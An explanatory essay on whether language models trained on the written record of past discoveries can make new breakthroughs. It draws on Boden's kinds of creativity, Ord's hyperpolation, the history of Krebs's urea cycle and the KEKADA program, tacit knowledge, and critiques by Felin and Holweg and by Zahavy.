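# Can language models learn to make new breakthroughs from the written record of old ones?

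## What is the argument, and what would count as a breakthrough?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text. Its developers train it on a vast collection of writing, including papers, books, histories, code and discussions that describe past breakthroughs. A breakthrough here means a result, method or idea that matters to its field and that nobody knew before. The argument is that a program trained on so many accounts of discovery might learn to make discoveries of its own. The objection is that a reader could know every such account ever written and still be unable to discover anything new.

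In pretraining, the main stage of training, a program gives the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make what the human author actually wrote slightly more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. Nobody programs any chemistry into the model. If it learns any, that is because doing so improves its predictions of chemistry papers.

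Developers now usually add reinforcement learning with a verifier. The model attempts tasks, a procedure such as a proof checker or a program test marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain no text, so it cannot be recalling a discovery that people made later.

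### The argument

1. The written record describes breakthroughs.
2. A description of a result need not contain the method that produced it.
3. So learning the written record need not confer the ability to produce the next breakthrough.

Both premises are hard to deny. A library of newspaper stories about lottery winners describes thousands of wins, truthfully and in detail, but nobody could learn to win by studying it. But the conclusion is only "need not", not "cannot". The multiplication table, for example, lists products without giving a procedure for multiplying, yet a patient pupil with a long enough table could work out the procedure and multiply numbers that the table omits. Logic alone cannot show whether the record of, say, organic chemistry is more like the lottery stories or more like the table.

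The argument needs two more premises to get from "need not" to "cannot". The first is that the method appears nowhere in the record, not even spread thinly across thousands of accounts. The second is that the model has no other source for it. The second premise is already doubtful for the models of 2026, because their training included practice against verifiers as well as text.

### Three claims that people run together

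The modest claim is that even if text describes breakthroughs, it does not follow that a learner can acquire the ability to make them from that text. The lottery stories are enough to prove this. No achievement by an AI system could make the claim false, because an invalid inference can still have a true conclusion. Evidence can show how wide the gap is, in a given field, between describing breakthroughs and teaching someone to make them. For instance, it can show whether published papers leave out the steps that led to the result, and whether people with only the papers can do the work.

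The claim that no text-trained model can produce a breakthrough is much stronger. One genuine case would refute it, but the answer must have been absent from the training data (researchers call its presence there contamination), and the model must have reached it because of its training on text. The second condition is the main source of difficulty. In a 2025 online discussion started by the AI researcher Abram Demski, one participant offered FunSearch as an example. In this Google DeepMind system, a language model wrote millions of small programs and an evolutionary search kept the good ones. A few of those programs built a larger example of a certain combinatorial object than any previously known. Another participant replied that this was a poor example of a language model discovering something, because the model had served as a program generator inside a larger system. Both descriptions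 are accurate. Such a success refutes the impossibility claim for the whole system but not for pretraining alone. To test pretraining alone, one could compare a model before and after its practice with verifiers, or train a model only on old texts and see whether it arrives at what people found later.

Another claim is that text-trained models produce breakthroughs too rarely to matter. A single breakthrough would not refute it. *LLM Daydreaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar distinction between a "fundamental incapacity" and a "practical incapability". The post's discussion proposes asking whether models have insights as often as human scientists do, instead of whether they have them at all.

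That calls for a rate, which requires knowing how many attempts were made as well as how many succeeded. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no information on how many other problems had cost as much without producing a result. Long-run records of discoveries are also evidence of how rare breakthroughs are. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) includes such records, which show that the pace has changed in some fields and not visibly in others. People also tend to forget the human baseline, which is that most people who read the scientific literature never make a breakthrough either.

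### A scale of novelty

Much of the disagreement comes from using "new" for quite different things. Four steps cover most cases.

The lowest level is a new fact. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast and ran the experiments itself. Adam found things nobody had known, but the kind of question and the methods were already familiar.

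Recombination comes next, and it joins existing ideas that nobody had joined before. King's example is Don Swanson's 1986 work connecting writings on fish oil and blood thickness with writings on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome.

The next level up is solving a problem that has already been posed. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. According to the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, mathematicians tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years, though they knew exactly what a proof would have to establish.

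The highest level is conceptual novelty, a new concept or framework that lets people ask questions they could not have stated before. Einstein's account of gravity as the curvature of spacetime is the standard example. No follower of Newton could have asked how much a star curves spacetime. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, offers a rough test of conceptual novelty. Once someone explains the idea in words, other people can understand it and build on it, which they cannot do with the output of a black-box computation.

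The scale ranks results by how much the existing record already supplied, not by their importance. It is a poor guide to what a language model will find hard. Adam's facts sit on the bottom step, but reading alone could not have established them with any certainty, because someone had to examine the yeast. A proof of a famous conjecture sits two steps higher and needs no laboratory.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

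Philosophers had drawn similar distinctions before language models existed. Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) describes three ways of arriving at new ideas. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking with mostly unspoken rules, and finds new ideas that those rules already allow. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when August Kekulé dropped the constraint that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, which allowed benzene to be a ring and led to a new branch of chemistry.

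Recombination is what Boden calls combinational creativity, and conceptual novelty is close to her transformational kind. New facts and solved problems mostly come from exploration. The match is loose, though. Chemists could already ask what shape benzene had, so Kekulé solved an existing problem, but his answer also changed the rules, as transformational creativity does.

Boden also conceded that no sharp line separates exploring from transforming. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. A critic who wants to dismiss an AI result as "mere exploration" can therefore usually do so. But a model that could only explore might still do a large part of science, because on Boden's account the great majority of original scientists do exploratory work, and even Crick and Watson spent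 most of their time on it.

Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. Only the second kind counts as a breakthrough, but Boden held that the same kind of thinking produces both. If she was right, testing whether a model can rediscover an old result it hasn't seen gives evidence about its ability to find new ones.

Boden expected combinational creativity to be the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. A program could join ideas "until kingdom come", but it lacked the general knowledge that lets a person see which combinations are worth anything. That forecast looks odd today, because pretraining has since supplied something very like that knowledge. In an earlier article, *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden had argued that the difficulty lay more in evaluating new ideas than in generating them, and that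 view has held up better.

### Ord's hyperpolation

People often say that language models merely interpolate. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) defines interpolation precisely and adds a third term, hyperpolation, to the usual pair of interpolation and extrapolation. Suppose someone knows a function's value at certain points and wants to estimate it at a new point.

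The convex hull of the known points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For points on a line, it is the stretch between the outermost two. The affine hull also allows negative weights and weights above 1, as long as they still add up to 1. It is the smallest flat space, such as a line or a plane, that contains all the points. Interpolation is estimating at a point inside the convex hull, extrapolation is estimating outside it but within the affine hull, and hyperpolation is estimating outside the affine hull, in a direction in which the data do not vary.

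Ord shows that this sometimes works. Suppose all the measurements lie along the line y = 1 in a plane and fit the curve √(x² + 1), a hyperbola. The 1 under the root looks arbitrary. Replacing it with y² gives √(x² + y²), the distance from the origin, whose graph is a cone. The cone predicts a value of 5 at the point (3, 4), although nobody has measured anything off the line. Infinitely many other surfaces pass through the same curve, including one that repeats the curve at every value of y and predicts about 3.2 at that point. The cone is favoured because it is simpler than the curve that led to it, and Ord suspects that hyperpolation is promising only in such cases. He connects it with abduction, which means forming a hypothesis that would explain an observation.

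Ord gives Mendelian inheritance, quantum mechanics and non-Euclidean geometry as scientific examples of steps in a new direction, and he links the idea to Boden's transformational creativity. In 2024 he thought that weakness at hyperpolation was a large part of what limited AI models. He took their apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science as a suggestive sign of this. Models have since produced such results, but his diagnosis could still be right if those results turn out to be very advanced interpolation and extrapolation. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that hyperpolation must be harder for people too, so a model's weakness at it is little evidence by itself of whether the present approach will fall short.

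*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that as the number of dimensions grows, the chance that a new case falls inside the convex hull of the data approaches zero, unless the amount of data grows exponentially. Images and texts have very many dimensions, so "it only interpolates" is literally false of almost any model that works on them, including unimpressive ones. Hyperpolation, Ord's own category, is impossible once the data include d + 1 points in general position in a space of d dimensions, because the affine hull of those points is already the whole space. Ord sketches a version for data on curved surfaces that avoids this problem, but nobody has coordinates for scientific ideas, so hyperpolation is a metaphor when applied to them.

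"Recombination" can be defined just as broadly. Ord remarks that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, and the theory would still go beyond anything in the Bible. If rearranging old words counts as recombination, so does every breakthrough anyone has written down.

### How the debate took shape

The question in its current form comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In 2023 he asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that something known to cause one symptom also caused another, and would see a cure. He was asking about recombination, the kind of novelty that a huge memory should help with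 most. Amodei answered that the models were not yet skilled enough, but said "I don't really have an answer" to why their advantage in knowledge had not already made up for this.

In 2023, the economist Alex Tabarrok quipped that the models had made such connections and nobody had asked them for any. He was less sure by February 2025, when he returned to the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* and passed on Patel's report that no good answers had come in. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, later suggested that models might need to use a lot of computation on background search, most of it wasted, before unexpected ideas turned up, in which case more reading would not have helped.

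In the same month as Tabarrok's post, Cole Wyeth, who writes on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, put the argument more bluntly. Wyeth wrote of language models in "My model of what is going on with LLMs": "They have never done anything important." Wyeth said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had contributed no new insight to any science. Demski replied with a second-hand story about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. A model explained what was going wrong and proposed a change that worked, and the chemist could not find the idea in print. Demski concluded only that the number of insights was above zero. The story is weak evidence, because the idea may have been in the training data even though the chemist could not find it.

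When pressed on what would count as a breakthrough, Wyeth answered "conceptual knowledge production", and added that a proof of any open conjecture would do, provided that nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. Those are two different steps on the scale. AI has since proved famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026, working with the model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by computer.

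So the claim of impossibility is false of whole AI systems, at least for problems people have already posed, and the dispute is now about whether they can produce new concepts. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* grants that earlier AI results in mathematics, including one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, were laborious and hard to get right, but calls them unenlightening, the product of "known approaches out of known pieces". King is far more optimistic about automating science, but says it is still unresolved how a machine can invent concepts that its designers never specified.

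## What does the written account of a breakthrough leave out?

How much a model could learn about discovery from text depends on how much of the method people wrote down. In 2023 the software engineer Steve Newman argued in *Process vs. Product* that training data contains very little of it, because developers train models on finished books and working code, without the editing and debugging that went into them. The training data for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories, but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle worked out the plots.

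Newman's other example was long multiplication. Teachers show children the procedure and make them practise it, rather than giving them a list of products and hoping they spot the pattern. GPT-4 got 3523 times 5573 wrong in all ten attempts, so it had evidently not worked out how to multiply from examples alone.

A finished text also doesn't show what kinds of steps went into writing it. Someone drafting chapter six of a textbook may realise that an idea needs introducing earlier, and go back to change the outline instead of writing the next word. Readers of the printed book can't see that this happened.

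Newman thought models would have to learn from the process itself. Developers could record people at work or let a model attempt a task many times, but he expected either method to be expensive and to need repeating for each new task. He also listed some ways he might be wrong, including that models might become able to talk themselves through a complex problem step by step, perhaps with the help of suitable training examples. He was "fairly skeptical" of this, but it is roughly what happened. Developers used reinforcement learning with verifiers to train models that write out long chains of reasoning, and these models can multiply, debug and change their plans partway through a task.

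The forecast held up poorly, but the diagnosis was fairly accurate, since models learned much from practice that they had not learned from more finished books. One of Newman's doubts also still applies. He pointed out that a model can write a million novels, but asked how anyone would score them.

### Older complaints about the scientific paper

Philosophers have long distinguished finding an idea from defending it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach named the two the context of discovery and the context of justification. Scientific papers belong almost entirely to the context of justification. Karl Popper held that conceiving a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor is open to it, as the philosopher Stephen Downes recounts in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990). If Popper was right, papers leave out a general method of discovery because none exists.

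In a 1963 radio talk called "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?", the biologist Peter Medawar argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind them, though he wasn't accusing anyone of inventing results. The standard paper presents the observations first and lets the conclusions seem to emerge from them, whereas a working scientist starts with a guess that determines which observations are worth making. For a language model, this could be more harmful than leaving the thinking out, because a model that learns to predict thousands of these papers well also learns their misleading order of events.

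Written accounts leave out some know-how because nobody ever put it into words, even in thought. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for know-how that people use but do not, or cannot, write down. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found an example among builders of the TEA laser, a gas laser driven by high-voltage pulses. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) retells it. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor joined by a lead to the top electrode. The capacitor was about the size of a car battery, so a builder who had only the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, and the laser would not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, and a short lead has low inductance,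 so it does less to hold back a sudden rush of current. A builder could get this right without having heard of inductance. In the original study, Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone.

People left the length of the lead out of their accounts because they didn't know it mattered, not because they were keeping it secret. Once they understood it, they wrote it down, and any model can now read about it. Tacit knowledge of this kind is missing from the record mainly while the work is new, which is when someone trying to make a discovery most needs it.

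Besides manual skills, published accounts tend to leave out the failed attempts, the reasons for choosing the problem and the order of events. The published account of one of the best-documented discoveries in biochemistry leaves out all of these.

### How Krebs found the urea cycle

Mammals get rid of surplus nitrogen by turning ammonia into urea in the liver. The German biochemist Hans Krebs worked out how in 1932 with a medical student, Kurt Henseleit. The answer fits on three lines:

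- ornithine + carbon dioxide + ammonia → citrulline + water
- citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water
- arginine + water → ornithine + urea

Ornithine, an uncommon amino acid, is consumed at the start of the reaction cycle and re-formed at the end, so a little of it can help turn a lot of ammonia into urea. Krebs announced this in two short papers. The first described ornithine turning directly into arginine, and the second added citrulline as a step between them.

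The historian Frederic Holmes reconstructed how they made the discovery. According to Downes, Holmes used the published work, both men's laboratory notebooks and interviews that Krebs gave years later. The entry *Krebs, Hans Adolf* on Encyclopedia.com sets out the sequence.

Krebs began studying how urea forms in July 1931. Between August and October, his and Henseleit's many experiments on liver slices only confirmed that amino acids and ammonia yield urea in the liver and in no other tissue. In November they started adding other substances to see whether any changed the rate of urea formation. They added ornithine to one of these experiments "almost as an afterthought". Together with ammonia, it raised the rate dramatically, which nothing else had done.

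They spent the next weeks testing chemical relatives of ornithine and checking whether ornithine was giving up its own nitrogen. By February 1932 Krebs knew that only ornithine had the effect and that very small amounts were enough. He was also sure that it had something to do with the breakdown of arginine into ornithine and urea, a reaction that biochemists already knew well. But he couldn't see the connection. Then, in late March or early April, he realised that the liver might make arginine from ornithine by a different route from the one that breaks arginine down. He wrote out the simplest equation that would balance:

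ornithine + 2 ammonia + carbon dioxide → arginine + 2 water

It fitted so well that he quickly sent off a paper, although he saw at once that four molecules were unlikely to react in a single step.

The equations leave out the fruitless autumn and the weeks when Krebs had a striking result but couldn't explain it. They also reverse the order of events. The cycle explains why a small amount of ornithine has a large effect, but that effect was discovered about four months before the cycle.

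The equations also don't show why Krebs picked this problem. He wanted to know how urea forms, but he also wanted to see whether a particular technique would work on a complicated synthesis. The technique involved slicing tissue and measuring the gases it took up or gave off, and he had learned it during four years as Otto Warburg's assistant in Berlin. When he suggested using it to study metabolism, Warburg told him that such experiments were of no interest. Warburg had also taught him to run many experiments without worrying whether each was worthwhile. That habit may be why Krebs tested ornithine in the November series at all.

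Krebs's most famous discovery was the citric acid cycle, the main pathway by which cells get energy from food. For years he had tried on and off to connect citric acid with the way cells burn food. By the autumn of 1936 he had evidence of how tissue makes citric acid, but he did not know what happened to it next. In late April 1937 he read a paper by Carl Martius and Franz Knoop that proposed a route for its breakdown, and about six weeks later he sent his account of the cycle to *Nature*. The paper gave him the piece he was missing. Other subscribers to the journal it appeared in could read it too, but few of them had spent years on the other half of the problem.

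### A program built from the history

Downes reports that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed with Popper. Simon thought discovery was a kind of problem-solving and that one could analyse it. In 1988 he and Deepak Kulkarni turned Holmes's history into a program called KEKADA. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) explains how it works.

The program keeps a list of hypotheses, with a tally of the experiments for and against each one. It picks a hypothesis, proposes an experiment and sets an expected result, such as urea forming at a rate of between 2 and 10 units. A person then types in what happened. If the rate was 20, KEKADA abandons its current line of search and starts investigating the surprise. It has a set of strategies for this, such as changing the apparatus to try to make the effect bigger, testing whether related substances behave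 the same way, or leaving out one ingredient at a time to see which ones matter.

One KEKADA run followed some of Krebs's later work. It started from the surprising finding that ornithine gives off ammonia in slices of kidney. KEKADA proposed trying other amino acids, and they gave off ammonia too, so the program moved on to how amino acids in general lose their nitrogen. One of them, glutamic acid, then yielded less of a certain product than expected. KEKADA proposed adding arsenite, which blocks some reactions, and the output of ammonia rose, which the program had not predicted. One possible explanation was that a side reaction had been using up the ammonia. The next experiment combined glutamic acid with ammonia, and they formed glutamine. Before Krebs, nobody knew that glutamine played any part in metabolism.

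KEKADA also rediscovered the urea cycle, the structure of common alcohol and the production of an electric current by magnetism. Of its 43 rules of thumb, 28 were not specific to any one science, and 31 were useful in more than one task. Rules that came largely from the history of one biochemist's work also worked on a problem in physics. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn discovery from process traces, the records of how people reached a result.

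This evidence is weaker than it sounds, though, because Kulkarni and Simon knew the answers when they wrote the rules. They also chose the surprise that the program started from each time, and a person supplied every experimental result. They said that KEKADA would not make a good experimental scientist, partly because real scientists used many more rules of thumb. In the abstract of their first report, *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988), they also conceded that the program does not capture the full detail of what happened.

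Downes's more basic objection was that laboratory notebooks do not record thought. Scientists use them for results and procedures. The physicist Robert Millikan filled his with columns of figures and remarks such as "beautiful, publish this". Also, for much of the time Henseleit did all the experiments and took all the notes, whereas KEKADA imitates a single mind. A later program, the Urea Modeler, drew on Krebs's and Henseleit's complete notebooks and also reproduced the discovery, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *urea cycle* page. If two different programs can arrive at the same cycle, doing so is weak evidence that either works as Krebs did.

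This matters less to a learner than to a historian, because a rule of thumb can be useful even if Krebs never followed it. The bigger limitation is that Kulkarni and Simon wrote the rules by hand, drawing on a historian's years of work, so KEKADA doesn't show that a model could extract such rules by predicting the words in a notebook.

### Process traces are text too

The obvious reply to Newman is that notebooks are also text, as are letters, drafts, successive versions of a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) and software change histories. Occasionally a whole discovery takes place in writing. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Polymath project by inviting readers of his blog to work on a problem together. Over 37 days, 27 people posted about 800 comments, including wrong turns, and by the end they had the outline of a proof.

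People sometimes write the process down, but not often. The Polymath comments came to about 170,000 words. Developers train models on trillions of words, and it would take almost six million projects the size of Polymath to produce one trillion. Software is the big exception, because programmers' tools routinely save their successive changes. Laboratory notebooks are at the other extreme, since few are public and many are lost. Krebs's survived because he kept nearly everything. When he left Germany in 1933, after the Nazis had dismissed him, he took his notebooks and "sixteen wooden boxes and several suitcases" of apparatus, according to The National Archives' *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir Hans Adolf Krebs*.

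A small share might still be enough. Newman suggested that a model might need much less data if the data showed the process, and he described an early attempt by Google, which trained a coding tool on the sequence of edits its programmers had made instead of on their finished code. Given a blank file, the tool first wrote a simple program that worked, then added features one by one, going back to change earlier parts when necessary. But the data contained only the edits, so the tool learned nothing from the time programmers spent thinking between them.

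Models can also learn from the reasoning that other models write out. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions from its larger model R1. Those solutions include false starts and corrections, but they mostly concern problems with known answers, whereas researchers can spend nine months in a laboratory without knowing whether there is anything to find.

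### The missing failures

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that scientific publishing favours conclusions over process, positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit the prevailing theory over those that don't. Reading more papers cannot correct this bias, because the additional papers share it. Their running example is the search for solid materials to carry the charge inside batteries. If several groups tried a family of materials and gave up on it without publishing, a model that has read every paper on the subject could still recommend that family.

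Their best evidence that records of failures are useful is a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model, though not a language model, on unpublished notebook records of failed chemical syntheses. The model did better than experienced chemists at choosing the conditions for making new compounds of a certain type.

Bisht and colleagues go further and conclude that a record filtered for success cannot teach anyone when to abandon a hypothesis. They rely on tests of AI agents. In one evaluation of more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26%. This is a serious weakness in a skill that Krebs needed in November 1931, when one result stood out from the others. But the figures don't show what causes the weakness. To find out, someone would have to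 compare two similar models, one trained on records that include failures and one trained on records that leave them out.

The same problem affects Bisht and colleagues' own experiment. They gave 12 leading models about a hundred recent papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses. Different companies' models produced ideas almost as similar to each other as one model's repeated answers were. For the materials papers, taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. Training on the same filtered papers could cause this similarity. So could the later stage of training in which developers adjust models towards answers that people prefer, the explanation Bisht and colleagues emphasise.

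The strongest objection to their argument is that a learner doesn't have to read about failures if it can learn from its own. They accept this for mathematics, where a proof checker can reject a bad step within seconds, and they don't argue against autonomous discovery there. They also recommend training scientific models on simulators, which would produce many failures to learn from. So the lack of failures in published papers is a fundamental obstacle only where experiments are slow or expensive. A synthesis, for example, can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

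To capture knowledge of that kind, Bisht and colleagues want journals to accept negative results, experienced researchers to annotate videos of laboratory work, and AI systems to register every hypothesis publicly before testing it. These are mostly proposals, and Bisht and colleagues describe the existing efforts to collect such material as preliminary. The video proposal is also hard to reconcile with their claim, taken from Polanyi, that tacit knowledge is impossible to put into words, since useful annotations would put at least some of it into words.

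### What scientists only say aloud

Collins and Thorne, writing in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, think the most important omission is conversation. Small groups of experts talk over new scientific ideas when almost nothing has been written about them. Most of the ideas go no further, and the rest gradually reach print. A language model learns from the writing produced at the end of this process.

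Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to judge which papers deserve attention through years of talk within a closed community, to which no model has access. Their main example comes from physicists who study gravitational waves. Collins sent some of them a paper that attacked the standard method of detection. It looked professional, and its author was a physics professor, but they all decided not to follow it up. Among other reasons, they had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were incestuous, and the paper read like the work of a crank.

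Yet several of those reasons concern published facts, such as who publishes in a journal and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria by reading, but reply that a purely statistical test of relevance would also throw out every radical new idea. That may be so, but the physicists ignored the paper even though they knew they might be missing an unknown Einstein.

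In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which contains a car and the other two goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models the same puzzle, except that the players were the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, but the ten people whose answers they counted all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

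The contrast is striking but somewhat inflated, because Collins and Thorne left out four of the fourteen people who replied, two for answering without an explanation and two for arguing about the original puzzle. They also predicted that models would get the question right within a year or two, because by then people would have discussed it in print. On their account, models seem to grow cleverer largely because the people who write the text have dealt with more problems. This is hard to test with a well-known puzzle, since a model could succeed through better reasoning or because the answer was in its training text.

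A problem whose solution nobody has ever written down is a fairer test. Collins and Thorne say that models fail as soon as they meet questions that the written record doesn't discuss. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge reached with Claude in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with their account. People had discussed the hypothesis at length, but before that month there was no written proof for a model to learn from. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines may contribute to what they call hypernormal science, in which everyone agrees on the procedures and progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics could perhaps count as hypernormal, but they define such work as limited only by time and resources, not by any need for creativity, which would be an odd description of a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

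## Can a predictor of text go beyond the people who wrote it?

Even a complete record of how people made their discoveries might not be enough to teach a model to make new ones, because pretraining only rewards it for predicting what people wrote. It seems to follow that a perfectly trained model would write what those people would have written, and so could never go beyond them. Several writers have developed this suspicion into arguments about what such a model could do in principle.

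### The imaginary model of 1633

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, imagine a language model trained on everything people had published by 1633, the year the Roman Inquisition tried Galileo for holding that the Earth goes around the Sun. Almost all the astronomy in its training data would put the Earth at the centre. The data might include Copernicus's book, but centuries of opposing texts would outweigh it. If someone asked the model about Galileo, its answer would be that he was deluded. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe, because educated people at the time took astrology seriously. On this account, a model uses how often people have repeated a claim as its measure of truth, so it can't distinguish a correct fringe belief from a crazy one.

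Felin and Holweg use the term "data–belief asymmetry" for a belief that goes beyond or against the existing evidence. Someone who always followed the usual advice, to believe things only as strongly as the evidence supports them, would have little reason to look for evidence that doesn't exist yet. Felin and Holweg think discoverers often start with a belief that looks unreasonable, and that the belief leads them to run the experiments that vindicate it. A model fitted to past data has no such beliefs, so they expect no new knowledge from it beyond "random flukes".

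The claim about frequency is the weak point, because a language model estimates what comes next in a particular text, not what most people think. Galileo published his *Dialogue* in 1632, so it would be in the training data, and a model would predict the second half of that book badly if it kept producing claims that Galileo was wrong. A model's answer to a question also depends on the role it has been given. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, a blog post from April 2024, shows this with Claude 3 Sonnet, which answered no when asked whether a table is conscious, but suggested ways in which a table might be when told to answer as a creative scientist who develops theories of unexpected phenomena.

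That only lets the model voice an unpopular belief, which is the easy part. A model that will defend heliocentrism on request will presumably defend astrology too. But people have the same problem, and Felin and Holweg admit that it is hard to tell in advance whether a strange belief is deluded or ahead of its time.

The thought experiment also tests whether a model can choose between positions in an old dispute, rather than whether it can make a discovery, because Copernicus's theory had already been in print for 90 years by 1633. Researchers have since built models whose training text stops at a chosen year, so they can study the question with real experiments as well as thought experiments.

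### The Wright brothers

Felin and Holweg's main historical case is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued from data on birds that it was impossible, since no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and the heaviest struggled to get off the ground. Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith in aerial navigation". The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 while trying to fly. Wilbur Wright joked that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

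Wilbur and his brother Orville divided flight into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. They also studied birds, but they looked at how birds position their wings in a turn instead of how much birds weigh. They built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. They flew in December 1903. A model trained on the scientific opinion of 1900 would probably have agreed with LeConte, and the measurements that proved him wrong didn't exist until people who disagreed with him made them.

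The brothers probably didn't believe in flight against the evidence, though. Birds are heavier than air, and they fly. LeConte had shown only that very heavy birds don't, which is weak evidence about a machine with an engine. The brothers asked the Smithsonian for records of earlier attempts and studied them closely. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate published by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School points out that the brothers had 30 years of aviation research and failure to build on. So one could equally say that they reasoned better than LeConte from much the same literature, which a predictor could in principle do too. Felin and Holweg also acknowledge that they chose the example "opportunistically", and plenty of inventors have ignored the evidence and been wrong.

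The Wright brothers could not look up the lift of a wing that nobody had tested. Felin and Holweg argue that a model that can't act on its environment can't produce new knowledge about it, and the same point appears even in the critical blog post. This limit applies equally to a person who only reads, and it goes away if the model can order experiments.

Felipe Csaszar, who studies strategy at the University of Michigan, adds in the same debate that humans also learn only from past experience. He suggests several ways for AI to go beyond its data, including searching huge numbers of possibilities and having several models challenge each other's assumptions. These methods are additions to a text predictor, so they are a better argument for AI systems as a whole than for pretraining.

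### Einstein in the lift

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, grants language models much more than Felin and Holweg do. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he helped to build the mathematics system AlphaProof. He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans:

- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so these beans are white.
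- Induction: these beans are from the bag, and they are white, so perhaps all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction: all the beans in the bag are white, and these beans on the table are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. But he considers them "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produces the starting assumptions of a new theory.

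Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory had almost no errors to correct. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass gravity pulls on equals the mass that resists acceleration. Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, but astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. A learning program improves by comparing its predictions with the data and reducing the error. If the error is already close to zero, Zahavy argues, nothing in this process would lead the program to rethink space and time. It would be more likely to explain Mercury's drift by adding a planet, as the astronomers did.

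Einstein imagined that someone falling off a roof would not feel their own weight, and that someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects "fall" to the floor exactly as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent, which became a founding assumption of general relativity. Zahavy says that Einstein reached this idea by simulating a bodily sensation, which a program that has only words cannot do. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the most likely disease from a list of known ones. He also concedes that a model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

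There was an error to learn from, although it was a mismatch between theories rather than between a theory and a measurement. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, which fitted badly with the field theories that physicists had developed for electricity and magnetism. This conflict was in the published literature, and Zahavy himself thinks an AI searching for inconsistencies could plausibly have found it. He replies that finding a fault is different from knowing how to fix it. That is true, but the difficulty of finding the fix doesn't clearly make it impossible for a model.

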